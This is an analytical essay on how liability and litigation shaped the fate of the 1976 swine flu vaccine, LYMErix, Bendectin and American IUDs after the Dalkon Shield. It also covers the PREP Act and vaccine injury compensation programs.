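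Congress was unsympathetic. Henry Waxman, a California congressman, asked whether insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to blackmail Americans into paying higher rates. Under pressure, the industry planned a shared insurance pool. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, American insurers would cover the first $12.5 million of each manufacturer's losses, for high fees, but the plan's sponsors could find nobody at home or abroad to cover losses above that.

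### The government becomes the defendant

An unrelated outbreak ended the deadlock. In early August the press reported deaths from a respiratory illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. By the time laboratories ruled it out, a bill drafted over a weekend was moving through Congress. Ford signed it on 12 August as Public Law 94-380.

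Under this law, anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer. If the claim failed, they could sue the government in federal court without a jury. The government could recover what it paid from a manufacturer that had been negligent. The insurers returned once they had only negligence to cover. They collected $8.5 million in premiums and kept it all because no negligence was found.

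The companies withheld their doses until the law passed and then released them, so liability was almost certainly holding up supply. But they were also bargaining, with vaccine they had already made and wanted to sell. Before the outbreak, opponents of indemnity in the health department had argued that the number of vaccine makers had been falling for years for reasons unrelated to liability, and that nobody had shown that liability would drive out the rest. The events of 1976 are evidence against that argument only for an unusual product, which the government expected to buy at close to cost and give to almost everyone within months.

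Sencer and Millar believe the dispute did lasting damage to public trust in the vaccine. In their view, people who heard that manufacturers would not accept liability for the vaccine concluded that something was wrong with it, so they were quick to blame it for any illness that followed.

### A rare harm appears

About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* (2013) reports that 3% to 10% die and a fifth still cannot walk after six months. Swine flu had not reappeared, and officials suspended the program on 16 December.

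Schonberger and colleagues (1979), in *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. They estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 adults vaccinated, mostly within five weeks. A more recent review, *Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2024), gives a lower estimate of about half a case per 100,000. At these rates, vaccinating 45 million people would have caused between 220 and 450 cases.

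People filed more than 4,000 claims, and about 1,600 lawsuits followed. The government had paid over $72 million on more than 750 claims by the time Kitch wrote in 1985. It did not require people with Guillain-Barré syndrome to prove fault, and it accepted the vaccine as the cause if the illness began within ten weeks of the injection. Anyone who fell ill later had to prove causation. John Padgett, for example, developed the syndrome 16 weeks after his injection, and causation was the decisive issue in his case before Judge Suttle.

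The government won nearly all the cases it fought, and only six people outside its settlement policy recovered money in court. One of them had developed serum sickness, an allergic reaction that no population study had linked to flu vaccine. The consent form had warned of severe or fatal reactions, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it did not name serum sickness.

### Were the insurers wrong?

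Kitch says events proved the manufacturers' fears well founded, and the figures support him. The government's payments come to $1.60 for each person vaccinated, while the program's whole budget was $137 million, or about 70 cents for each of the 200 million people it hoped to reach. The four manufacturers' first layer of insurance would have totalled $50 million, so the claims would have reached the layer that nobody would underwrite, even before legal costs and with fewer than a quarter of the planned doses given. Private insurers might have paid less than the government did, since they could have argued that nobody knew of the risk when the vaccine was sold, although they would also have faced juries.

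However, the insurers did not foresee Guillain-Barré syndrome. They expected a large number of unfounded claims, but many of the claims that came were valid. The government paid for more cases than the vaccine probably caused, partly because a ten-week rule also compensates people who would have fallen ill anyway. But the vaccine did cause hundreds of the injuries. At the relative risk of 7.6 given in the 2013 paper, a vaccinated person with the syndrome could easily show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. Expected liability exceeded the true harm by much less for the swine flu vaccine than for DTP.

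Waxman's view that the vaccine posed little risk was also reasonable, since no trial of ordinary size can detect an injury that strikes one person in 100,000. Because the pandemic never came, the vaccine did more harm than good, and a longer standoff would have spared some people paralysis. If the virus had spread as the 1918 flu did, the same risk would have been trivial compared with the deaths prevented. The insurers were right that they could not price the risk, but they were not weighing it against those deaths, so their judgment is little evidence of whether the country should have taken it.

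### LYMErix and the arthritis theory

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection, spread by tick bites, that can damage the joints, heart and nervous system. *The Lyme Disease Vaccine Paradox* (2026) estimates that more than 476,000 Americans contract it each year. SmithKline Beecham won approval for a vaccine, LYMErix, in 1998. It prompted the body to make antibodies against OspA, a protein on the surface of the bacterium. A tick that bit a vaccinated person swallowed these antibodies, which disabled the bacteria in its gut before they could enter the wound.

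In the main trial, two doses prevented about 49% of cases and three doses 76%, according to *What Stage Are We at in the Development of Vaccines* (2025). The company distributed about 1.5 million doses.

The safety concern came from the trial's lead investigator, Allen Steere. Some people with Lyme disease have arthritis that persists after antibiotics, and Steere and his colleagues noticed that a short stretch of OspA resembles a protein on human white blood cells. They suggested that in people with certain immune genes, the immune response to OspA might also attack the joints. The vaccine consisted of OspA, so in theory it might trigger the same reaction. Steere presented the idea in May 1998 to a panel advising the FDA. The panel had not been briefed on it, according to *The year that shaped the outcome of the OspA vaccine* (2022). He then published it in *Science* in the same week that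 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published his trial results. *Lessons Unlearned* (2026) notes that the hypothesis was based on eleven patients.

In December 1999 a Philadelphia law firm brought a class action accusing SmithKline Beecham of concealing its Lyme vaccine's risk of arthritis. Newspapers and television covered people who said the vaccine had crippled them. In January 2001 the FDA's advisers reviewed the reports of illness since the launch and found no causal link with arthritis. Laboratory work also weakened the theory, because the human protein provoked only a slight response from the relevant immune cells. As with any vaccine, nobody could rule out a very rare reaction, but there was no sign of the excess arthritis that the lawsuits alleged.

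Sales still collapsed, and the company withdrew LYMErix in February 2002, citing poor demand. It settled the class action the following year, paying the lawyers' fees but nothing to the claimants.

### What ended LYMErix

SmithKline Beecham was more exposed to lawsuits than the maker of a childhood vaccine. LYMErix was for people aged 15 to 70, and the 1986 compensation program did not cover it because the CDC did not recommend it routinely for children. Anyone who blamed it for an illness could go straight to an ordinary court, but had no compensation fund available if the suit failed.

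Even so, LYMErix seems to have been withdrawn because it ran out of buyers, not because of the direct cost of the lawsuits. DTP, by contrast, still had buyers when liability drove up its cost and its price quadrupled. *Vaccination against Lyme disease* (2013) attributes the LYMErix withdrawal to poor sales and suggests that the public's reaction to the vaccine mattered most.

The product had other weaknesses. The CDC's advisers said only that people often exposed to ticks should consider it, which gave doctors little reason to bring it up. A course took three injections over a year at roughly $50 each, with boosters likely to follow, and failed to prevent about a quarter of cases. Antibiotics cure most people who catch the disease early. But all this was true from the start, when the company was selling hundreds of thousands of doses, so it explains why the market was small better than why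 it disappeared. Some decline was likely, though, once the keenest buyers had finished their course.

The arthritis scare is the best explanation for the rest of the fall, and the lawsuits were part of the scare. They kept the allegation in the news while the evidence was turning against it. It is impossible to measure how much they added, since the theory had already appeared in *Science* and patients were telling their stories without a lawyer's help. If liability did contribute to the end of LYMErix, it did so mainly by frightening customers, which a cap on damages would have done little to prevent.

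No company has sold a human Lyme vaccine since. Pfizer and the French company Valneva agreed in 2020 to jointly develop one, so the risk of lawsuits evidently does not deter every company. Their vaccine also targets OspA, but its designers removed the cause of the old concern about autoimmunity, according to *Lyme disease control 2.0* (2025). In March 2026 Pfizer announced that four doses had prevented about 70% to 73% of cases in a large trial. CIDRAP's *Lyme disease vaccine shows over 70% efficacy in phase 3 trial* reports that the trial missed its main statistical goal, partly because fewer participants than expected caught the disease. The European Medicines Agency accepted the application for review in August, according to BioPharm International (2026).

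BioSpace, a trade publication, predicts that memories of LYMErix will make the new vaccine hard to sell. The companies may have better legal protection this time. They tested the vaccine in people as young as five, and a routine recommendation for children would allow it to be added to the compensation program.

### Immunity for emergency products

The 1976 law covered a single vaccine. In 2005 Congress created a standing version of it, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. The Health Secretary can declare an emergency, or a credible threat of one, and name vaccines, drugs and devices as "covered countermeasures". People injured by these products can't sue the companies that make and distribute them, or the staff who administer them, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

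Wilful misconduct is much harder to prove than negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. A careless company therefore keeps its immunity, whereas in 1976 the government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had helped to pass the 1976 law, called the 2005 law a "Christmas present to the drug industry", according to the insurance trade journal Carrier Management (2020).

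During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials did not have to repeat the negotiations of 1976. Manufacturers shipped their vaccines as soon as the FDA authorised them. The government had also ordered very large quantities in advance, so immunity from liability was not the only reason they shipped so promptly.

Injured people can apply to a separate fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* explains that the fund pays medical expenses, lost income and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering, and that applicants cannot appeal to a court. They must apply within a year of receiving the product and show that it directly caused a serious injury. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs this fund and the administrative side of the childhood program. HRSA's *Countermeasures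 Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and its July 2026 figures for the childhood program show how differently applicants fare under the two programs.

| | 1976 swine flu law | 1986 childhood program | 2005 PREP Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a disputed claim | Federal judge | Special master, with appeal to the courts | HRSA, with no appeal to the courts |
| Payment for pain and suffering | Yes | Up to $250,000 | None |
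| Successful claims | Over 750 of more than 4,000 filed | 13,189 of 26,508 decided | 109 of 7,407 COVID-19 claims decided |

By June 2026 only 60 of those 109 applicants had received any money, and another 6,745 COVID-19 claims were still pending. The fund was not designed to handle so many claims. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the fund had received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic.

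Many of the illnesses may be coincidental, and the COVID-19 figures include treatments as well as vaccines, so a success rate of 1.5% does not prove that the fund is turning away thousands of injured people. But about three quarters of the rejections were for missed deadlines or missing records rather than medical reasons. Of the 1,566 claims that HRSA decided on the medical evidence and the seriousness of the injury, 7% succeeded, still far below the childhood program's rate of about half.

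*Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) criticized federal schemes for giving manufacturers near-total immunity and injured people modest compensation at best. Lawyers for claimants want COVID-19 vaccines moved into the childhood program, which they regard as more open and more generous. The move would require further action by regulators and Congress, according to CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*.

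## Bendectin, the morning sickness drug withdrawn in 1983

The FDA approved Bendectin in 1956 as a prescription tablet for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. It combined doxylamine, an antihistamine, with pyridoxine (vitamin B6). Until 1976 it also contained a drug for muscle spasms. At its peak, up to a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it, according to *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*, a short history by FDA officials (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014). Its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling it worldwide on 9 June 1983.

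Bendectin may be the clearest of the historical cases, because the company withdrew it even though the FDA never found it unsafe. Merrell Dow blamed bad publicity and the burden of litigation, and the FDA announced the same day that the decision was "independent" of any FDA action. The FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) confirmed that safety was not the reason, after a review of published studies and reports of side effects from several countries.

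### The lawsuits

Around 1960 thalidomide, another drug that pregnant women took for nausea, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of children. Doctors were therefore alert to a possible repeat, and from the late 1960s some wrote to medical journals about deformed babies whose mothers had taken Bendectin. In October 1979 the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, announced a "New Thalidomide-Type Scandal". Law firms also ran publicity campaigns. The first major trial opened in Florida in January 1980, and by the time of the withdrawal more than 300 suits were pending.

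In September 1980, FDA advisers reviewed 13 population studies of Bendectin. Eleven showed no link with birth defects, and two suggested a weak link with heart defects and cleft palate. The advisers concluded unanimously that the data as a whole did not show an association. They still recommended a leaflet for patients and wanted doctors to prescribe the drug only when simpler measures had failed.

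Most of the lawsuits came after Bendectin had left the market. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) counted 1,319 federal cases against Merrell Dow in 1985 alone. By 1992 there had been more than 2,100 claims, about 1,700 of them from children, according to *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations*, a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts.

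In June 1984, with a jury already chosen for a consolidated trial in Ohio, the company offered $120 million to settle every present and future claim. An appeals court ruled that the trial judge had no power to bind all claimants to such a deal, as the Southern District of Ohio's *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1985) recounts. The trial went ahead in 1985, and the jury's verdict for the company resolved more than 1,200 claims at once.

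Juries in individual cases were harder to predict. In 1987 a Washington jury awarded one family $95 million, including $75 million in punitive damages. Merrell Dow told the Pink Sheet that it had won 13 of 17 trials by then (*Bendectin $95 Mil. Judgment Against Merrell Dow*). Viscusi and colleagues found eleven awards against the company in 1986, averaging $7.1 million, which is hard to reconcile with four lost trials unless the court records list claimants separately or include other drugs. The Federal Judicial Center found that only one plaintiff's verdict from about 30 trials survived appeal, and it was reduced to $450,000. According to the publisher's summary of Sanders's *Bendectin on Trial*, a book-length study of the litigation, nobody collected any damages at all in twenty years.

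### Birth defects that would have happened anyway

Birth defects occur in 2% to 3% of births whether or not the mother took Bendectin, as the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995) notes, and the cause is usually unknown. Doctors prescribed the drug to 17.5 million women between 1957 and 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Drug Bendectin Win Appeals Round* (1995). If each had one baby after taking it, 350,000 to 525,000 of those babies would have had a birth defect even if the drug caused none.

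In *Bendectin*, a review of the medical literature, Brent (1995) made the same calculation for particular defects. Among an estimated 30 million pregnancies exposed to the drug, he expected about 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and 240,000 with malformed hearts by chance alone. Brent had testified for the company in four lawsuits, but this part of his argument depends only on the ordinary rate of each defect and the number of users.

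The 2,100 claims amount to about one for every 170 to 250 birth defects that would have occurred by chance. The company could therefore face ruinous litigation even if more than 99% of the affected families did not sue.

Timing, which usually helps separate coincidence from cause, could not show whether Bendectin had caused a birth defect. Morning sickness tends to begin between the third and eighth weeks of pregnancy, when the embryo's organs are forming and drugs can do the most damage, so nearly every woman who took Bendectin took it when a harmful drug would have acted. A mother who remembered taking it then, and whose child was born without a hand, had good reason to suspect the drug but no way to check whether it was responsible.

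The kind of defect is a better clue to whether a drug was the cause. Drugs that damage embryos generally produce a recognisable pattern of defects, as thalidomide did, because they interfere with particular stages of development. Brent's list of the conditions that plaintiffs attributed to Bendectin includes cleft lip, deafness, club feet, a vaginal cancer and several hereditary disorders. That range looks much more like a sample of everything that can go wrong in pregnancy than the effect of one drug.

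### What the studies found

Researchers studied Bendectin mainly through cohort and case-control studies. The cohort studies compared the babies of women who had taken the drug with the babies of women who had not. The case-control studies compared how often the mothers of children with and without birth defects had taken it. The cohort studies in Brent's review cover more than 13,000 exposed and 120,000 unexposed women.

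McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, in *Bendectin and birth defects* (1994), pooled 16 cohort and 11 case-control studies and estimated the relative risk of any malformation at 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.88 to 1.04. Separate estimates for heart, limb, mouth and genital defects ranged from 0.81 to 1.11, and none differed significantly from 1. An earlier pooled analysis produced estimates of 1.01 from cohort studies and 1.27 from case-control studies. The case-control estimate was also compatible with no effect. Mothers of affected children may try harder to remember which drugs they took, which would raise case-control estimates.

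Some individual studies did find a link, and plaintiffs could point to them. A 1979 study found that mothers of children with heart defects were more likely to have taken the drug, with an odds ratio (close to a relative risk when the outcome is rare) of 1.8. But researchers who test dozens of defects will find some associations by chance. In a study of 31,564 newborns in California, Shiono and Klebanoff checked 58 categories of malformation and found three that were significantly more common after Bendectin, including an abnormally small head at about five times the usual odds. At the usual 5% threshold, 58 tests should produce about three significant results by chance, but half of those should make the drug look protective. Three apparent harms is therefore only slightly more than chance predicts. For major malformations overall, the odds ratio was 1, meaning the study found no association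 with the drug.

Nobody can prove that a drug never causes a birth defect. The top of McKeigue and colleagues' confidence interval, 1.04, would mean about one extra affected child per 1,000 users. A more recent cohort study from Quebec linked the same ingredients to more major malformations, including spina bifida. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, the 2026 review that reports this finding, otherwise describes the combination's safety record as favourable. One contrary study doesn't outweigh more than two dozen, but the evidence only supports concluding that any true risk is too small to detect reliably, which leaves open a risk above zero.

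### What happened when women stopped taking it

If Bendectin had been causing many birth defects, the national rate should have dropped after the drug was withdrawn. The table shows how large the drop would have been, assuming that 2.5% of babies would have a defect without the drug and that a quarter of pregnant women took it.

| If Bendectin multiplied the risk by | Extra defects per 1,000 users | Fall in the national rate after withdrawal | Share of users' defects due to the drug |
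|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 2% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 50% |

CDC monitoring data show the same rate of birth defects in 1985–87 as in 1978–80, when use was at its peak. In *Bendectin and birth defects. II* (2003), Kutcher, Engle and colleagues plotted specific defects against sales from 1970 to 1992 and found no change that followed the end of use. A 20% drop would have been hard to miss, but better diagnosis or changes in the age of mothers could easily hide a drop of 1% or 2%. The trend therefore rules out a large effect but provides little evidence about a tiny one. However, a claimant relying on population figures needed the relative risk to be above two, and the trend data most firmly exclude an effect of that size.

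Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15–16 in 1981–87, according to Slaughter and colleagues. Neutel and Johansen (1995), in *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default*, found that admissions were 37% higher in 1983 and 50% higher in 1984 than in 1980–82. They put the extra hospital costs for 1983–87 at $73 million in the United States and $16 million in Canada.

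This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the figures from Slaughter and colleagues, the higher rate begins in 1981, two years before the withdrawal. Frightened women and cautious doctors had already started to give up the drug, which could explain an early rise, but so could a change in how readily hospitals admitted patients. A comparison with Canada, where doctors kept prescribing the combination, should settle the matter, but the accounts disagree. Neutel and Johansen report similar increases in both countries, while *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy*, a paper from a Canadian helpline, describes a threefold rise in the United States and no such trend in Canada. The withdrawal probably put some women in hospital, but the number is unknown.

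### Why a company that kept winning left

By 1983 Merrell Dow's insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, while Bendectin's annual sales were about $13 million. That left about $3 million for all other costs, including making and distributing the tablets. Viscusi and colleagues, citing a newspaper report from the day after the withdrawal, put legal expenses at almost a full year's sales. The two figures probably overlap, since premiums pay partly for lawyers, but either one suggests that the exit condition was met or very nearly met, because expected liability had equaled the margin on each sale.

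Court judgments contributed almost nothing to that cost. The company settled several hundred suits, but by its own account "for very small amounts". It still had to pay to defend the cases it won and to insure against a large loss. Nobody in 1983 could be sure that appeals courts would overturn nearly every large award. A year later, Merrell Dow offered $120 million, more than nine years of Bendectin's sales, to settle claims over a drug it believed harmless.

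Lawsuits over past pregnancies continued after the drug was withdrawn, with a surge of cases in 1985, but the withdrawal prevented claims over new pregnancies. Every additional 100,000 users would have had 2,000 to 3,000 children with birth defects, any of whom might have sued.

Merrell Dow might have raised Bendectin's price instead of withdrawing it, as Lederle did with DTP. But states required DTP for school, whereas a pregnant woman could do without Bendectin, or buy vitamin B6 and a sleep aid containing doxylamine separately. Lawsuits were the largest pressure on the company that anyone has quantified, but publicity, much of it about the lawsuits, was also shrinking the market.

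### Courts begin to screen the experts

The remedy came from judges, who grew less willing to let juries decide scientific questions. Congress passed no Bendectin law. Sanders (1993) read the transcripts of six Bendectin trials to learn why verdicts departed from scientific opinion, and concluded that a trial cannot adequately convey the weight of that opinion to lay jurors. Jurors see a few credentialed witnesses from each side without seeing that most of the field agrees with one side's witnesses.

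The decisive case concerned two children in San Diego, one born without a hand and the other with a very short arm. Their experts offered animal experiments, comparisons of Bendectin's chemical structure with that of drugs suspected of causing birth defects, and a reanalysis of population studies that had originally shown no link. The trial judge dismissed the case before it reached a jury. The lower courts relied on an old rule that scientific evidence must be generally accepted in its field.

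In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced the rule that scientific testimony must rest on methods generally accepted in the field. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence require trial judges to ensure that such testimony is relevant and reliable. Judges should consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, the method's error rate, and whether the field accepts it. The new test was looser in one respect, because general acceptance was no longer required, and Merrell Dow had to defend its victory again.

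In 1995, the Ninth Circuit applied the new standard and threw the case out. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that none of the plaintiffs' scientists claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and that only judges and juries had ever reviewed their work. The families' lawyer disputed the second point, saying that one expert had submitted research for peer review. Kozinski also required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of limb defects.

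Screening evidence addresses the problem at the right point, because a judge who excludes the only evidence of causation can end a case before trial. But it is slow and expensive. The San Diego case lasted more than a decade, and the Supreme Court ruled ten years after Bendectin was withdrawn. Screening also depends on good studies already existing. Plaintiffs complained that the company had sold the combination for two decades without meaningful tests of its effect on reproduction, and the lawsuits prompted some of the research that later cleared it. When a new product has few studies, a strict judge may turn away people the product injured because nobody has yet done the research that would prove their claims.

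### The return of the same ingredients

In 1992, a company petitioned the FDA to confirm that Bendectin had not been withdrawn for safety reasons. Confirmation would let manufacturers seek approval for copies without repeating the original clinical trials. Duchesnay, which makes the drug in Canada, filed a similar petition in 1997. The FDA agreed in 1999, after the litigation had ended. In late 2000, the Los Angeles Times article *Long Shunned, Morning Sickness Drug May Be Staging a Comeback* reported that the drug was about to return.

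Another 12 years passed before the FDA approved Duchesnay's version, Diclegis, in April 2013, based on a new placebo-controlled trial and the old safety studies. American women had gone 30 years without an approved drug for morning sickness. Fear of lawsuits may have prolonged the gap, but the FDA also took seven years to answer the first petition, and the market was less attractive because both ingredients were sold separately throughout.

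Doubts then arose about whether the drug works well. Navindra Persaud and Rujun Zhang, family doctors in Toronto, obtained the records of an unpublished 1970s trial that supporters of the drug had cited, and published them in 2017 as *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine for Nausea*. They found missing data, inconsistencies and a high dropout rate. A 2018 paper, *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial*, reexamined the trial behind the 2013 approval and noted that earlier reports differed in how they described its methods and outcomes. Persaud told MDedge, a medical news site, that he had no special concern about the drug's safety but objected that nobody had proved it effective.

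If he is right, the withdrawal harmed pregnant women less than its critics believe, and something other than the loss of Bendectin must explain much of the rise in hospital admissions. Neutel and Johansen's $73 million is nearly $15 million a year, which is more than the drug ever needed to earn to be worth keeping on sale. That comparison is relevant only if the tablets would have kept those women out of hospital.

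## Intrauterine contraceptives after the Dalkon Shield

An intrauterine device (IUD) is a small plastic object, often carrying copper or a hormone, that a doctor places in the womb to prevent pregnancy. In 1970 about one in ten American contraceptive users had one. By February 1986 manufacturers had withdrawn every major brand but one. The Dalkon Shield, one of the withdrawn brands, had injured many thousands of women and killed some. The others were much safer, but they resembled a dangerous product, whereas Bendectin had no dangerous similar product for its critics to cite.

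### A string that carried bacteria

Hugh Davis, a gynaecologist at Johns Hopkins, and Irwin Lerner, an engineer, developed the Dalkon Shield in 1968. Like other IUDs, it had a string that hung through the cervix into the vagina so that the woman could check the device and a doctor could remove it. Other makers used a single plastic filament for the string, but Davis and Lerner used many fine nylon strands in a sheath that was open at both ends. Fluid wicked up the string and carried bacteria into the womb.

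The bacteria could cause pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection that can scar the fallopian tubes and cause infertility. A woman who became pregnant with the Shield in place also risked a septic abortion, an infected miscarriage that can be fatal. By the time foreign sales ended in 1975, 15 fatal and 245 nonfatal cases had been reported, according to the legal scholar Sylvia Law in *Tort Liability and the Availability of Contraceptive Drugs and Devices* (1997).

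A.H. Robins, a Virginia drug company, bought the Shield in 1970. Davis had published a pregnancy rate of 1.1% without disclosing that he part-owned the product. Robins knew before the purchase that Davis's own data showed a rate of 5.3% and that there was no information on safety. Federal law did not yet require FDA approval for medical devices. Robins ignored warnings from its staff. By 1973, more than three million women were using the Shield. The company suspended American sales in June 1974, two days after the FDA asked it to, but waited until 1980 to advise doctors to remove the devices still in place.

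The first trial over the Shield opened six months after American sales stopped, so liability did not take it off the market. Liability did compensate victims and bring out evidence. In 1984 a former Robins lawyer testified that company officials had ordered him ten years earlier to destroy hundreds of incriminating documents, and that he had kept the most damaging ones. Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985 with about 5,100 cases and claims pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dalkon Shield Company Files for Bankruptcy*.

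By then Robins had paid $250 million to settle about 4,400 suits, and 11 juries had awarded $24.8 million in punitive damages, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Contraceptive Research and Development* (1996). A judge later ordered the company to set aside $2.47 billion for about 200,000 remaining claimants. By October 1995 the resulting trust had paid $1.42 billion to 185,000 women in more than a hundred countries, an average of about $7,700 each.

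In this case the lawsuits targeted a real hazard. Even the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the American tort system, accepts that the Shield caused unacceptably high rates of infection. The fund came to roughly $800 for every woman who had used the Shield. If Robins had expected a cost like that in 1970, it would have had a strong reason to test the string first.

### Why Searle left

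Ortho, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, withdrew the Lippes Loop, a plain plastic IUD from the 1960s, in 1985. Sheldon Segal, who developed the contraceptive implant Norplant, wrote in the same law review issue as Law that defence costs and the burden on legal departments drove out Ortho and G.D. Searle. He gave no figures for Ortho, so its reasons are hard to check.

Searle's are better documented. It sold the Copper-7, the country's most-prescribed IUD, and the Tatum-T. Both had single-filament strings, and the FDA had approved both as drugs because they contained copper. On 31 January 1986 Searle withdrew them, blaming "unjustified litigation" that had made future insurance "virtually unobtainable". The Pink Sheet printed the company's account of its cases:

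- Women had filed 775 suits in 12 years, of which 305 were still pending.
- Of the 470 closed suits, about a third had ended without payment. Searle had settled most of the others for less than a trial would have cost.
- Juries had decided ten cases, and Searle had won eight.
- Four recent victories had cost more than $1.5 million to defend, or about $375,000 each.

The two devices had combined sales of $11 million in 1985. At $375,000 a trial, taking all 305 pending cases to trial would have cost about $114 million, more than ten years of sales at that level. Searle would never have tried them all, but a company that settles every weak claim cheaply may attract more such claims.

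Searle also said that it had enough insurance and reserves for the existing suits. It had difficulty insuring devices it had not yet sold. A company spokesman told reporters that the business was "no longer economically sensible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Searle Taking 2 IUDs Off U.S. Market*.

Searle had other reasons to leave the IUD market. It sold contraceptive pills to the same doctors, and bad publicity about IUDs could have hurt those sales. To its new owner, the chemical company Monsanto, $11 million in IUD sales mattered much less than the risk of a wave of lawsuits. In 1988 a Minnesota jury awarded Esther Kociemba $8.75 million over a Copper-7 that she said had made her infertile. Monsanto's shares fell 8% on the next trading day, and the judge ruled that women could sue Monsanto as well as Searle.

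Kociemba's case was stronger than Searle implied when it spoke of unjustified litigation. She received her device in June 1977, a few months before Searle began warning doctors and patients about pelvic infection and infertility. Company records showed that Searle was debating whether the evidence supported a link while she was seeking treatment. Still, nothing suggests a deception like the one at Robins. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that, according to an FDA spokeswoman, the agency's first review of the unsealed documents indicated that the FDA had had the information all along.

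Searle eventually faced 2,063 suits, nearly two thirds of them filed after the withdrawal. It won 19 of 24 trials. Four of its five losses cost a total of $689,300, and the other was Kociemba's case. The company told a reporter in 1995 that the litigation had not significantly affected its finances. It never disclosed the full cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Copper-7 would have made money had it stayed on sale.

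### The copper device returns

After Searle left, only Progestasert, a hormone-releasing IUD made by Alza, remained on the American market. Some doctors and patients stockpiled the withdrawn devices.

The Population Council, a non-profit research organisation in New York, had licensed copper IUDs to Searle and now took back the American rights. It licensed them to a small new company, GynoMed, later called GynoPharma. The licence required the company to show that it had adequate liability insurance and to sell to public clinics at half price, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The company's copper device, ParaGard, went on sale in 1988.

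GynoPharma, a start-up, had therefore found the insurance that Searle could not, less than two years after Searle gave up. One difference may have been that women receiving ParaGard signed a form acknowledging its risks, which makes a failure-to-warn claim harder to win. By 1995 ParaGard had attracted one lawsuit in seven years, though few women were using it. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary had abandoned the Lippes Loop ten years earlier, bought GynoPharma that year.

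American women were slower to return to IUDs. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* (Kerger, Bernal and colleagues, 2016) collects national survey figures.

| Year | Share of US contraceptive users with an IUD | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10% | Shield about to go on wide sale |
| 1976 | 9.3% (married women only) | Shield gone, other brands on sale |
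| 1982 | 7.1% | Searle and Ortho still selling |
| 1988 | 2% | ParaGard arrives |
| 1995 | 0.8% | ParaGard dominates |
| 2006–08 | 5.5% | Recovery under way |

IUD use fell most steeply between 1982 and 1988, when the companies left the market. But it was already declining before then, and it more than halved again after a copper device returned, so lack of supply can't explain that last drop. The share of women with a favourable opinion of IUDs fell from about 40% in 1972 to 20% in 1985, before Searle withdrew, and to 16% in 1994. Many young doctors had also never learned to insert one.

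In Scandinavia, by contrast, 18.2% of married women of reproductive age used IUDs in the mid-1990s, and 7.2% did in the rest of Europe, including the former Soviet Union. These percentages include women using no contraception, so the gap with the United States was even wider than it looks. Europeans had access to copper devices throughout, and many went back to IUDs once research indicated that earlier studies had overestimated the risk. The comparison makes it unlikely that American women gave up IUDs because of a general defect in the devices. It can't show how much of the difference was due to lawsuits and how much to news coverage, doctors' habits or the popularity of other methods.

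### How the Shield distorted the evidence

Researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s often grouped all IUDs together. In a 1983 study cited by Law, Lee and colleagues analyzed them by type and found that Dalkon Shield users had five times the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease that users of other IUDs had.

A difference that large can make a safe device look dangerous if a study pools all IUDs. Kerger and colleagues estimate that the Shield had about half of the American IUD market by 1974. Suppose the other IUDs added no risk and the Shield multiplied the risk of infection by five. A study that pooled them would find that IUDs tripled the risk on average, and a reader would conclude that the Copper-7 tripled a woman's chance of infection.

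Studying copper IUDs separately did not immediately clear them of causing infertility. In 1985 Janet Daling and colleagues in Seattle compared 159 childless women who had tubal infertility with an equal number of new mothers. According to *New studies link IUDs, infertility; say copper devices safer* (1985), women who had used any IUD had 2.6 times the risk of tubal infertility, and the risk with copper devices was lower but still raised. Segal's statement that the claims against copper IUDs had no scientific basis is therefore too strong for 1985, when Searle was deciding whether to stay in the market.

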